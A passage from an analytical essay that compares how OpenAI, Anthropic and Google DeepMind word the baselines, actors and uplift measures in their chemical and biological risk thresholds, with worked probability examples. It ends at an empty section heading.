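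All of these, including GPT-3 and the protein tools, are "tools available in 2021" in the ordinary sense. OpenAI excludes frontier AI from the net new criterion but does not repeat that exclusion in the High threshold. An evaluator could therefore leave GPT-3 out of the baseline when deciding whether to track a risk but include it when measuring uplift. The practical effect is probably small, since GPT-3 was fluent but too unreliable to guide a novice through a long technical project. The protein tools also matter little for a threshold about novices and known threats.

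The same question matters a great deal for 2023. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February, GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out in March, and Claude 2 and Meta's downloadable Llama 2 followed in July. Specialised tools had also improved, and the code for RFdiffusion, a program that proposes new protein designs, came out that spring.

| | OpenAI, "tools available in 2021" | Anthropic, "2023-level online resources" |
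|---|---|---|
| Language models of that year | GPT-3, GPT-J | GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 |
| Do they count in the baseline? | Yes, on the plain wording | Not settled |
| Protein tools of that year | AlphaFold 2, RoseTTAFold | The same, and RFdiffusion |
| Limits on money and time | None on access; time not stated | Funding assumed; up to one year |

Anthropic did not specify whether the online resources included the chatbots of 2023. A literal reading of "the world in 2023" includes them, since ChatGPT was already online and free to use. Anthropic had excluded other companies' language models in its first policy but did not repeat that exclusion here, so a strict reader could conclude that it had changed its position.

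The stated purpose supports the opposite reading. If Anthropic wanted to measure the risk that the current generations of models were creating, it would make little sense to start counting after GPT-4. The company was still selling close relatives of its 2023 models when it wrote the footnote, so some of that risk already existed before the end of the baseline year. The purpose seems a better guide than the literal wording, but the text does not forbid an evaluator from including the chatbots in the baseline.

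If AI models available in 2023 count as part of the baseline, the month matters too. In January 2023 a novice had the first version of ChatGPT, and by December they also had GPT-4 and could download Llama 2 and run it privately. "2023-level" could mean either. OpenAI's baseline year, 2021, is ambiguous in the same way because AlphaFold 2's code was released halfway through it, but this matters much less.

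### The argument for freezing the date

The case for a fixed date starts from what a threshold is for:

1. The aim is to measure all the risk that AI has added.
2. A baseline that absorbs earlier models counts only what the newest one adds, and hides the part that built up before.
3. So the developer should freeze the baseline at a date before that build-up began.

To see how the steps connect, let R₀ be the resources of the fixed year. As before, R is today's resources without AI, and A is the AI that is already public. A then-and-now comparison sets an attacker today, who has the new model and everything else, against an attacker in the fixed year:

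**then-and-now difference = P(success | model, R and A) − P(success | R₀)**

This difference is the sum of three parts:

- **What the new model adds:** P(success | model, R and A) − P(success | R and A)
- **What earlier AI added:** P(success | R and A) − P(success | R)
- **What changed apart from AI:** P(success | R) − P(success | R₀)

A public baseline that already includes AI shows only what the new model adds, so it necessarily leaves out the uplift accumulated from earlier models. The race to the bottom described earlier is an example.

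Whether the aim is right is a matter of judgment. Someone who thinks a threshold should only guide what one company does with one model will reject the aim and care only about what the new model adds. Anthropic's footnote comes close to stating the aim. OpenAI defines High capabilities as ones that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", which is consistent with the aim but doesn't require it.

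The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. To count everything AI has added, a developer has to leave AI out of the baseline, but it could do that with a present-day baseline, as Google does. The advantage of a fixed date is that a baseline of 2021 tools excludes almost all chatbot-written material without any sorting, whereas a present-day baseline without AI will include some by accident. So the argument must also assume that AI's contribution has spread too far into ordinary resources for evaluators to remove it. This assumption is plausible today and will become more so.

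The argument also supports choosing an early date over a late one. If the resources available in 2023 include GPT-4, a 2023 baseline contains part of what the developer is trying to measure. OpenAI's earlier baseline year largely avoids this problem because the only models it includes are GPT-3 and its contemporaries.

OpenAI did not apply the same reasoning to AI research. Its High threshold for self-improvement is a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". Thezvi asked why the baseline was 2024, and argued that with a 2021 baseline OpenAI would already have been very close to the threshold in April 2025. A later baseline leaves out any gains made before it. OpenAI may have a good reason to treat the two risks differently, but it doesn't give one in the threshold.

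### Nobody can rebuild the internet of 2021

In practice, no evaluator can give a control group the internet of 2021. Web archives preserve many old pages but not the search engine that ranked them. Filtering today's search results by date is unreliable because site owners revise old pages. Participants who have spent three years asking chatbots to explain chemistry also can't forget what they learned during a trial.

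Defenders reply that the date defines a concept and is not a test protocol. Anthropic made the same distinction in its footnote when it called the threshold "conceptual". Other fields also use past baselines without recreating past conditions. Climate scientists, for example, measure warming from the late nineteenth century.

The comparison with climate is only partly reassuring, because people took temperature readings in 1880, but nobody measured how often novices with 2021 tools would succeed at making a weapon. A past baseline is easier to set when records exist, as they do for AI research but not for CBRN uplift. In its policy, Anthropic defined a dramatic acceleration in AI research relative to the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. It estimated that training compute had grown 4.2 times a year, that better algorithms were worth another 2.8 times and that improvements after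 training were worth about 3, which multiply to roughly 35 times a year. The figure for improvements after training was an informal estimate, but the other two came from published research.

Still, a trial run today can provide evidence about uplift relative to 2021. If a novice with today's non-AI resources is at least as likely to succeed as a novice with those of 2021, the gap measured against today's resources will be no larger than the gap measured against 2021's. Any AI-written pages that help the control group will shrink the measured gap further. A large gap is therefore good evidence that the model has reached the threshold, even though the control group used today's internet. A small gap is inconclusive, since the gap against 2021 resources might be larger.

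The effect of a hard-to-measure baseline depends on who has the burden of proof. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. Under that rule, difficulty in measuring the baseline pushes the company towards caution. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out.

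OpenAI's standing procedure is less strict. If a model's scores on the automated tests stay below levels set in advance, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has not reached High. The scores involve no comparison with 2021 unless whoever set the levels had that year's tools in mind. A conceptual baseline affects the outcome only if the people who set the levels and weigh the evidence use it, and outsiders can't easily check whether they do.

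### AI is not the only thing that changes

Another objection is that comparing the present with a fixed past date attributes to the model some progress that people made without it. Since 2021, for example, researchers have published new methods, and ordinary equipment and services may have become cheaper or easier to use.

Better defences have the opposite effect. If suppliers check their customers more carefully than they did in 2021, today's attacker does worse, and the difference shrinks even if the model is just as helpful. The lower-bound reasoning in the previous section can then fail, because a novice with today's non-AI resources might be less likely to succeed than one in 2021. Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities" when it explained its 2.x threshold. If that was right, errors from using the 2021 baseline mostly overstate the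 model's effect.

A developer could avoid both problems by giving the attacker with the model only 2021 tools as well:

**frozen comparison = P(success | model, R₀) − P(success | R₀)**

If both sides of the comparison can use only tools that existed at the fixed date, the model is the only difference between them. But this leaves out anything a model can do with newer tools. If a 2026 model can operate laboratory software that didn't exist in 2021, a comparison fixed at 2021 doesn't count that ability, although a real attacker would benefit from it.

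The companies' wording is consistent with both formulas. OpenAI refers to assistance that "the model can provide", which suggests that only the model should differ. But OpenAI tests models with the best software available now, which fits the then-and-now comparison better. Anthropic referred to "what potential attackers could achieve with full model access". Real attackers would also have today's internet, so this wording also seems to fit the then-and-now comparison.

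A baseline fixed at a past date counts some human progress as an effect of AI. The size of this error depends on how fast things change apart from AI. Over the first few years it is probably small compared with the improvement in chatbots, and smaller still for a novice, who can't make much use of new specialist methods, but it will grow over time. A developer could move the date forward from time to time, but the new baseline would then include all the AI released before that date. To update only the non-AI part, the developer would have to use a present-day baseline without AI, which would mean separating out what chatbots have written. That baseline would also hide some of AI's indirect effects. For a threshold meant to give early warning, the fixed date's error is the safer one.

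### What one company can still prevent

A baseline fixed at a past date also becomes less useful each year for measuring what one company can prevent. If public models already give novices most of the help that a new model would, the new model may add almost nothing, even though it offers far more help than was available at the baseline date. Withholding it or adding filters would then barely change an attacker's chances. The Frontier Model Forum's concern that baselines tied to a year may be too inflexible applies most strongly in this case.

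The threshold also stops distinguishing between models as capabilities spread. Even a cheap, unremarkable model may eventually offer a novice far more help than the tools of 2021 did. Nearly every general-purpose model could then count as High, and the label would no longer help a company decide which of its models deserve the most attention.

A defender of the fixed date can accept all this and still deny that the date is the problem. If nearly every model gives novices dangerous help, then nearly every model has reached the threshold. The developer could still use lighter safeguards where similar help is already available and can't be withdrawn, as long as it explains why. It would then use the fixed date to measure how far AI has shifted the risk, and decide separately what it can do about that risk.

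This defence works only if the date stays fixed, and the companies can change it whenever they revise their policies. Anthropic used "today" as its baseline in 2023, switched to a fixed year in 2024, and states no baseline in its current policy for either of its chemical and biological thresholds.

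## Thresholds that use human experts as the baseline or name none

Anthropic's current policy has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Anthropic does not specify in the main wording of either threshold what tools and information people would have without the model. A footnote to the higher threshold gives an example of the alternative to the model that Anthropic has in mind, but the lower threshold has no such footnote.

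### Significant help, compared with an unstated alternative

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches the lower threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect that February, uses the same sentence.

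Nearly the same wording appeared in a summary table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), and an appendix of detailed definitions added the comparison with 2023-level online resources. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, it kept the summary's wording and dropped the appendix. The baseline may have been lost only because it was in the appendix.

"Help" implies a comparison, because helping people means leaving them better off than they would have been. But the word leaves open what they would have had instead, which could be textbooks and a search engine, the online resources of 2023, or everything available today, including other companies' chatbots. The same model might help significantly compared with the first two baselines and hardly at all compared with the third.

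The third reading, which puts rival chatbots in the baseline, seems the weakest because Anthropic already deals with competitors' models elsewhere in its policy. If it relies on the argument that its own models add little to a risk other systems already pose, it must make that argument separately and get the board's approval. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's own contribution is small. That reading would give Anthropic credit for rival chatbots before it had made the separate argument its policy requires.

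Anthropic's standard for safeguards also states no baseline. For models that reach the lower threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using their products or stealing their model weights. If the comparison is with a world with many capable public chatbots, quite weak safeguards could meet this standard.

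### Why another document can't easily fill the gap

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each one must discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds. The February 2026 report had a chapter on known weapons, with sections on the threat and on what the models could do. For the August report, Anthropic looked at uplift trials, comparisons with expert performance, help with typical biological tasks and experts' impressions, according to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

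Every uplift trial has a baseline, because whoever runs it must decide what the comparison group may use. That baseline is not part of the threshold, so Anthropic could use a different one in its next report without revising the policy or recording the change in its changelog.

Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's SB 53, which sorts capabilities into tiers and covers all four kinds of CBRN threat. The law itself measures a model's help against what a human expert could provide. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, catastrophic risk includes a model's "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.

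A baseline written for SB 53 would not automatically apply to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because the two use "catastrophic risk" differently. The law's definition of the term starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Anthropic's policy uses it in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms, and leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents.

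The missing baseline currently makes little difference for Anthropic's strongest models, because the company already treats several of them as having reached the lower threshold. It matters more for a small, cheap model with borderline abilities. It would also matter if Anthropic wanted to relax its protections by arguing that similar help had become common.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the post introducing the rewritten policy, described the original as if-then commitments, under which stricter safeguards would follow if a model exceeded a certain capability. Outsiders can hardly check whether a model has crossed such a threshold when they don't know what baseline it is compared against. Anthropic concedes in the policy that its flexible approach has this kind of drawback, since developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. In *Anthropic Responsible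 Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi took the flexibility to mean that the policy's central principle was trust.

### From raising a team's level to replacing a specialist

Anthropic has rewritten the higher threshold twice since adding it in March 2025. In version 2.1, a model reached it if it could substantially improve the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs" that already had expert teams. Anthropic's examples were designing novel weapons, substantially speeding up existing processes, and dramatically lowering technical barriers.

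The appendix made this more specific by comparing two teams. With the model's help, people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists would have to come close to the abilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic therefore defined both the starting level and the target by human skill, but it did not specify what tools the junior team would have without the model. The footnote about measuring risk relative to 2023 was attached to the lower threshold, but it referred to the aim of "this policy", so it arguably covered both thresholds.

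The definition did not quite match the examples. A model that halved the time an expert team needed would be "substantially accelerating existing processes", but it might not help a junior team reach world-class level.

In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced both descriptions with a single description of a model that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The weapons had to be capable of causing far more damage than COVID-19. Apart from this required scale of harm, the threshold was now as open-ended as the lower one.

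Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, introduced a substitution test. A model reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team could use the model to complete the whole project, from design to deployment, when it would otherwise have to recruit "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". Anthropic lists no change to this threshold in version 3.4. According to that version's footnotes, the small number of specialists might be in the hundreds, and a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes.

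| Version | Who uses the model | What the model must do | Harm | Stated alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | State programmes with expert teams | Bring entry-level PhDs close to a world-class team | No scale given | The same team without the model; tools not stated |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Threat actors, such as expert-backed teams | "Significantly help" | Far beyond COVID-19 | None |
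| 3.4 (July 2026) | A well-resourced team | Take the place of a rare specialist | COVID-19 or worse | Recruiting the specialist |

If a model reaches the current threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing kind of protection to more uses of the model and to send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the threat. It recommends that the industry as a whole go further, with safeguards and security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to overcome reliably.

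### A baseline with the AI of 2023

Anthropic's footnote to the word "otherwise" in the substitution test gives the example of a world with "access only to the best AI models as of 2023". The team without the new model therefore still has GPT-4 and that year's other leading systems. Google's baseline excludes generative AI altogether, and Anthropic's 2.x policies left open whether the baseline includes AI.

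"Only" seems to limit the team's AI and nothing else. On that reading, the team has the latest research, equipment and services, plus the AI of 2023. With R for today's resources without AI, as before, and A₂₀₂₃ for the models of that year, the team's chance of success without the new model or a specialist is:

**P(success | team, R and A₂₀₂₃)**

This mixed baseline holds AI fixed and lets everything else change. It avoids one problem with a fixed date, because evaluators would not credit the model with improvements to ordinary laboratory equipment. But they would still have to decide how to treat research papers and manuals that people wrote with newer AI. One could also read the footnote as describing the whole world of 2023, and on either reading "e.g." makes the baseline an example, not a rule.

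Anthropic doesn't explain why it included the 2023 models. Including chatbots probably makes little difference, because 2023 chatbots could not do the work of a world-leading specialist, so the team would still have had to recruit one.

Specialised tools may matter more. "AI models" is broad enough to include the protein-design programs of 2023, which recent PhDs could use without a chatbot's help, but it excludes newer programs of that kind. If a design tool from 2026 lets the team manage without a specialist, evaluators could wrongly credit the language model that the team used alongside it.

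The footnote also addresses a weakness in the main text, where Anthropic calls expertise "currently" the main barrier. If several public models could do the specialist's work by 2028, expertise would no longer be the main barrier, and a developer could argue that its next model substitutes for nothing scarce. This argument fails if the comparison is with a world that has only the AI of 2023, because the team in that world would still have to recruit a specialist. Anthropic would have closed the loophole more firmly by putting the date in the main text.

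### Two ways to fill one vacancy

Under Anthropic's substitution test, the team is missing a specialist, so evaluators compare two ways of filling the vacancy instead of comparing the team with and without the model. The model has to be roughly as good for the team as the specialist would have been:

**P(success | team, model and R) ≈ or > P(success | team, specialist, R and A₂₀₂₃)**

The team must also have little chance of success with neither the model nor the specialist, or it wouldn't need to recruit anyone. Anthropic gives no probabilities, but the formula shows how substitution differs from help. Suppose the team would succeed 2 times in 100 alone and 20 times with a specialist. A model that raises the figure to 12 makes success six times as likely. Most people would call that significant help, but the model isn't a substitute for a specialist, because the team would still do much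 better with one.

Using a human expert as the baseline defines how large the difference must be, so evaluators don't have to argue about the word "significantly". They can give a model and an expert similar tasks and compare the results. But few people are qualified to judge whether a model can replace one of a few hundred specialists. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, noted that Anthropic's evaluations for this threshold may have involved fewer than ten experts.

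### A model that only speeds experts up

A model might let a team with a specialist finish in one year instead of five but be of little use to a team without one. Under the current wording, this model would not reach the threshold, because a team without a specialist would still have to find one. It would probably have met the capability part of version 3.0, since it significantly helps an expert-backed team. Version 2.1 explicitly listed acceleration.

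A model that speeds up experts' work can make expertise less scarce even if it replaces nobody. A specialist who had time to advise one team might now be able to advise five. If there are a few hundred such specialists in the world, many more projects could get their help, but a literal substitution test does not detect this.

thezvi was not very worried about modest speed-ups, such as the 1.42-fold uplift in a study that Anthropic cited, and expected AI to speed up nearly all mental work. A speed-up of ten times or more was a different matter. But the larger worry was about people becoming able to do things they could not reasonably have done before, which is close to what Anthropic's new test covers.

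According to the LessWrong review, Anthropic assesses whether models can "substitute for or meaningfully accelerate" expert researchers. If that is right, Anthropic is applying a broader test than its policy requires. This is cautious, but the company could go back to the narrower test without changing the policy.

### A model that replaces an expert in one step

If a model matches the specialist at one stage of a project but adds nothing at the others, whether it has reached the threshold depends on what else the team lacks.

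In a hypothetical project with three stages, all must succeed, and the chances of success at each are independent. A team with an 80% chance at each of the first two stages and 5% at the last succeeds about 3% of the time. If a model raises the team's chance at the last stage to 80%, it succeeds 51% of the time. A second team, with an 80% chance at the first stage and 5% at each of the other two, succeeds 0.2% of the time. With the model raising its chance at the last stage to 80%, it succeeds 3.2% of the time.

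The model makes both teams 16 times as likely to succeed, but only the first can now do without a specialist. Under Anthropic's explanation of the test, the model would meet it for the first team, because "end-to-end" describes what the team can accomplish "using the model", so the model doesn't have to do every stage itself. This explanation seems a better guide than a stricter reading of "functionally substitute", in which the model must replace everything a specialist does, because it begins with "That is" and so restates the phrase.

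An evaluator therefore has to decide which team to imagine. Recent PhDs with millions of dollars can presumably handle many stages by themselves, so a model with one narrow strength might be enough for some of them. In discussing Anthropic's August report, thezvi similarly said that an attacker may have only one bottleneck, or a few, and that a single conversation with a model might remove it. Anthropic had argued that its models' poor strategic judgment made a single conversation unlikely to help much. That argument works only if the attacker lacks judgment rather than a particular piece of knowledge.

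The second team's jump from 0.2% to 3.2% is below the substitution threshold but still notable. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, another LessWrong post, proposed keeping both of Anthropic's thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces such bottlenecks. The post pointed out that Anthropic had already introduced protections against novel weapons for a model it judged to be below the higher threshold.

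Neither threshold covers a well-resourced team that uses a model to make a known weapon more easily, because the lower one is about people with basic technical backgrounds and the higher one is about novel weapons. By thezvi's account, Anthropic assumes that such teams could already make known weapons, so AI would not affect them much. Thezvi objected that making the task a lot easier still matters. That seems right, because a team that could succeed may still have a substantial chance of failing. If a model raised its chances of success from 40% to 80%, the uplift would be larger than in many of the novice cases that the lower threshold is meant to catch.

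### Whether the May 2026 revision raised the bar

The revision raised the capability requirement but lowered the harm requirement. The capability requirement is stricter because any model that can replace a specialist also helps significantly, but a model can help significantly without replacing anyone. Version 3.0 required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while version 3.4 requires only damage comparable to it or worse.

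So neither version is stricter in every case. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team's work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19 reaches the 3.0 threshold but not the current one. A model that replaces the specialist for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19, but can't help with anything worse, reaches only the current threshold.

The higher capability bar probably matters more in practice than the lower harm bar. Models are likely to become very useful to experts well before they can replace them, so the old wording would have applied earlier. The lower harm bar would make the threshold apply earlier only if models could replace specialists for pandemic-scale weapons long before they could significantly help with worse ones. That is possible, but the two tasks probably require many of the same skills.

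Anthropic said it made the change so that the wording would "better track the threat model of concern". In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, quoted in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company called the change a "clarification of the intent" of the old threshold. It added that its past arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one.

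Even if Anthropic is right about its past arguments, the new threshold may require more capability than the old one. A model that fell short of the old threshold would then fall short of the new one too. Anthropic's statement doesn't address whether a model that would have crossed the old threshold would also cross the new one, which is the more informative comparison. The lower harm bar also makes reusing the old arguments less safe than it sounds. An argument that a model could not help with anything far worse than COVID-19 doesn't show that it couldn't replace a specialist for something as bad as COVID-19.

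ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms and policies, pointed out that Anthropic had made this judgment by itself and that outside reviewers or regulators might see it differently. The new version took effect two days before Anthropic defended it in the system card. This left outsiders almost no time to comment before Anthropic applied the threshold, though it doesn't show that the company changed the threshold to suit the model.

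Thezvi found substitution for scarce expertise reasonable as a main scenario, but criticized the threshold for now covering only that and leaving out other ways a model could help. Thezvi also objected more broadly to how companies treat thresholds. If a model technically crossed one but seemed harmless, thezvi expected the developer to change the threshold or find a way around it. If a model fell short but was obviously dangerous, the developer would probably act as though it had crossed. Thezvi thought companies should need much stronger reasons to relax a rule, especially with a release pending.

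### OpenAI's threshold for a system that works alone

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology and chemistry if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that the model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI states no baseline for this criterion, but "enable" implies one, because a model can't enable experts to do what they could already do. The second criterion covers a model that works through connected equipment without human intervention, and it applies to regulated biological threats as well as novel ones.

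The second branch needs no baseline because no human does the work. Taking away the model leaves only idle equipment, so the chance of success without it is zero:

**uplift = P(success | model and equipment) − 0**

The model's uplift is its own chance of success, so a competitor's release can't make that uplift look smaller, as it could under a public baseline.

Somebody has to give the system its instructions and probably load the equipment, and OpenAI does not define how much of this counts as human intervention under this branch. Whether a model meets the branch also depends on the equipment. As laboratory automation improves, the same model that once needed a person at some stage might be able to finish the job without one.

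The main case this branch misses is an attacker who is willing to do some of the work. A model that can plan a whole project and correct every mistake, but needs a person to carry out a few routine steps, falls outside the branch because it isn't working alone. Yet an ordinary assistant is much easier to find than a world-leading specialist. If the threat is a known one, OpenAI's High threshold would probably apply. If it is new, coverage depends on whether the person counts as an expert under the first branch.

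The two companies can therefore classify the same model differently. A model that lets a team of recent PhDs develop a novel weapon without a specialist meets Anthropic's higher threshold, but it meets OpenAI's Critical threshold only if recent PhDs count as experts. A model that could make a known, regulated biological threat by itself would meet OpenAI's Critical threshold but not Anthropic's higher one, because the weapon is not novel.

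## Which actor is compared, and how large a difference counts

Whether a recent PhD counts as an expert matters for more than OpenAI's Critical threshold. With a baseline such as "today's internet", an evaluator can't estimate the chance of success without first deciding who is using it. A specialist may find nearly everything they need there, while a beginner doesn't know what to search for or which of two conflicting papers to believe.

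According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside testers found that in chemistry and biology the model could save time for technically trained users but was of minimal, and sometimes negative, use to people with less training. Its answers lacked detail and added little to open sources. Presumably trained users can fill in missing steps and notice mistakes that would stop or mislead someone without training.

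A more capable model could help beginners more than specialists. If its answers were complete and reliable, beginners would no longer have to fill in gaps, and specialists would gain little because they already knew most of the content. The actor who gains most can therefore change from one model to the next, and a threshold written for one kind of actor may miss uplift to another.

### How each company describes an attacker of modest means

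OpenAI defines a novice as someone with a relevant technical background, even if only a basic one. Fortune (2025) described "novice uplift" as allowing people with limited scientific knowledge to create dangerous weapons, which suggests a less skilled actor. The difference matters because someone who has worked in a biology laboratory may succeed with help that would be useless to someone who hasn't.

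Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in a STEM subject (science, technology, engineering or mathematics). This is broader than OpenAI's definition, which requires a relevant background that a mathematics graduate with no laboratory experience arguably lacks. Anthropic also includes groups, so its evaluators could consider several graduates with complementary skills.

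Google now describes the actors it considers only by their resources, as "low to medium resourced actors", and doesn't define the phrase. Its ordinary meaning covers a trained microbiologist with a modest budget, whom OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's lower threshold both exclude.

| Framework | Training | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Basic relevant technical background | Not stated, apart from unlimited access to 2021 tools | Not stated |
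| Anthropic, version 2.2 (since replaced) | Basic STEM background, no initial specialised expertise | Funding assumed, no amount given | Up to one year |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, lower threshold | Basic technical background, such as a STEM degree | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google, version 3.1 | Not stated | Low to medium resources | Not stated |

### Money, time and training affect both sides

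The actor's money, time and training affect the chance of success both with and without the model, so having more of any of them can increase or reduce uplift.

Suppose an attacker with almost no money can't buy equipment and fails with or without the model, so uplift is zero. With enough money for a small laboratory, the same person succeeds 1% of the time alone and 6% with the model, an uplift of 5 percentage points. With enough to hire specialists, the rates are 40% and 42%, an uplift of 2 points. An evaluator who considers only very poor or very rich attackers would miss the largest uplift. Google seems to have a similar pattern in mind, since it expects low to medium resourced actors to get the most CBRN uplift.

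Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy no longer mentions money in its threshold for known weapons, so an evaluator could assume that the actor has only a student's savings or that the actor has a wealthy backer. Only the threshold for novel weapons refers to a well-resourced team with millions of dollars.

Saving an attacker time matters most under a deadline, such as Anthropic's former one-year limit. If the attacker has unlimited time, the same saving may hardly change their chances of success. Google DeepMind found that the uplift from Gemini 3 Pro was mainly in time savings, and judged it insufficient to cause additional harm at a severe scale because the answers had limited detail and novelty. Google's threshold sets no deadline, so readers can't tell how much time it assumes an attacker has.

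Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework ruled out only "initial" specialised expertise, so the attacker could spend part of the allowed year learning, with or without the model. A good textbook or online course would then raise the baseline, which is what the attacker could do without the model.

Even a precise description of the actor covers people of varying ability. If one graduate in 100 is unusually able, and a model raises this person's chance of success from 1% to 31% but does nothing for the other 99, the group's average chance rises by only 0.3 percentage points. If 1,000 graduates from such a group made an attempt, that would still mean three more successes on average. None of the three companies specifies whether evaluators should look at the average member of the group or the most able.

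### "Meaningful", "significantly" and "material"

OpenAI's threshold is "meaningful" assistance, and Anthropic's is whether a model can "significantly help". Google's main CBRN level describes the size of the harm but uses no adjective for the uplift. In a lower level, Google applies "material" to the risk of an attack.

The policies give no basis for treating "significantly" as a higher bar than "meaningful". OpenAI uses both words for High capability. It requires meaningful assistance in the biological and chemical threshold and describes High capabilities in general as ones that significantly increase existing risks. In statistics, a difference is "significant" if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. This depends partly on sample size, so a trivial effect can be statistically significant in a very large trial, and a dangerous effect can fall short of significance in a small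 one. Anthropic appears to use the word in its everyday sense.

OpenAI's threshold requires assistance to be meaningful and also to *enable* novices to create a threat, and the verb may matter more than the adjective. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 6%, it has arguably given meaningful help, but 94 novices in 100 still fail. A strict reading of "enable" requires success to become likely, while a looser one requires only that some novices succeed who would otherwise have failed. OpenAI describes the associated risk as a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state actors. This favours the looser reading, because a small increase in many people's chances of success can make attacks more frequent.

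Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar problem with a conjunction. Its summary referred to helping people create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them, while its appendix referred to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. A model that helped greatly with production alone would clearly meet the appendix's wording but might not meet the summary's "and", which the current policy also uses.

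None of the three companies puts a number on uplift in its CBRN thresholds. METR, an AI evaluation group, counted twelve companies with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so these three are only part of the industry. Companies use numerical pass marks in particular trials, but they can change a pass mark without changing the threshold.

Anthropic came closest to explaining the gap. In a footnote to version 2.2, it wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and kept a list of specific CBRN capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. It treated the list as sensitive but planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic may therefore have had a fairly definite test for "significantly" that the public couldn't see. In version 3.4, it says it can't yet specify in great detail,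 in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

The companies do use numbers in their thresholds for other capabilities. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is whether models could replace its whole research staff at no more than five times the cost, and another is whether progress has doubled. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes achieving a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A company can check these figures against its own records, but it has no such records for CBRN uplift.

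It is reasonable to distrust an exact figure, because if a policy required a difference of 5 percentage points, evaluators would still have to guess whether the true difference was 3 or 8. But a number would limit what they could disagree about, whereas a company under pressure to release a model can choose a convenient reading of "meaningful". Publishing a range, with the reasons for it, would help even if the estimates stayed rough.

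### Google's expected-harm test

Under Google's main CBRN level, uplift must result in "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm, in the statistical sense, is the average over everything that might happen, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Google publishes no formula, but for one kind of attack by one kind of actor the natural one is:

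**additional expected harm = attempts × change in P(success) × harm per success**

An evaluator would then add up the results across actors and "reference scenarios", the routes to harm that Google analyses. The framework doesn't list these scenarios.

The formula holds the number of attempts fixed. A model might also encourage people to try who otherwise wouldn't have, or save a group enough time to try twice. If N₀ and p₀ are the number of attempts and the chance of success without the model, and N₁ and p₁ are the same figures with it, the fuller version is:

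**additional expected harm = (N₁ × p₁ − N₀ × p₀) × harm per success**

OpenAI and Anthropic have also considered how many people might attack, but as a reason for having a threshold. Neither made the number of attempts part of the threshold. OpenAI was concerned about frequency, and Anthropic justified its 2.2 threshold partly by the risk that a model could "greatly increase the number of actors" able to cause this sort of damage.

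Google's phrase "severe scale" could describe either the expected harm or the individual attacks. If it describes expected harm, a 1% chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people counts as 1,000 deaths, and many small attacks could add up to a severe total. If it describes individual attacks, only those that cause severe harm count. Google has a separate level for attacks that cause less than severe harm, which suggests it means individual attacks. But then the threshold doesn't specify how much more likely a severe attack has to become. Almost any useful model might raise that probability slightly, so Google must have some minimum in mind.

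Google DeepMind estimated harm using published research, case studies, expert surveys and the judgment of its own staff. It called the estimates "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data, and used them to prioritise scenarios and get a rough idea of magnitude. Experts make the final decision by judging all the test results together.

Google adopted this approach in September 2025, having previously assessed mainly what a model could do in isolation. It described the new framework as better calibrated to real-world harm. The change probably affected at least one result. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, had set off Google's early warning for CBRN. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about as well on a virology test, but it did not set off the warning under the new framework. Google still kept its CBRN safeguards in place for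 Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution.

Expected harm is closer to what the public should care about than the uplift to one imagined novice. But it gives a developer more estimates to be optimistic about, which is a serious drawback when the threshold depends on the developer's own judgment. A low guess at the number of attempts can cancel out a high estimate of uplift, and outsiders can't check the guess unless the developer publishes it.

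### A thousand novices and five expert teams

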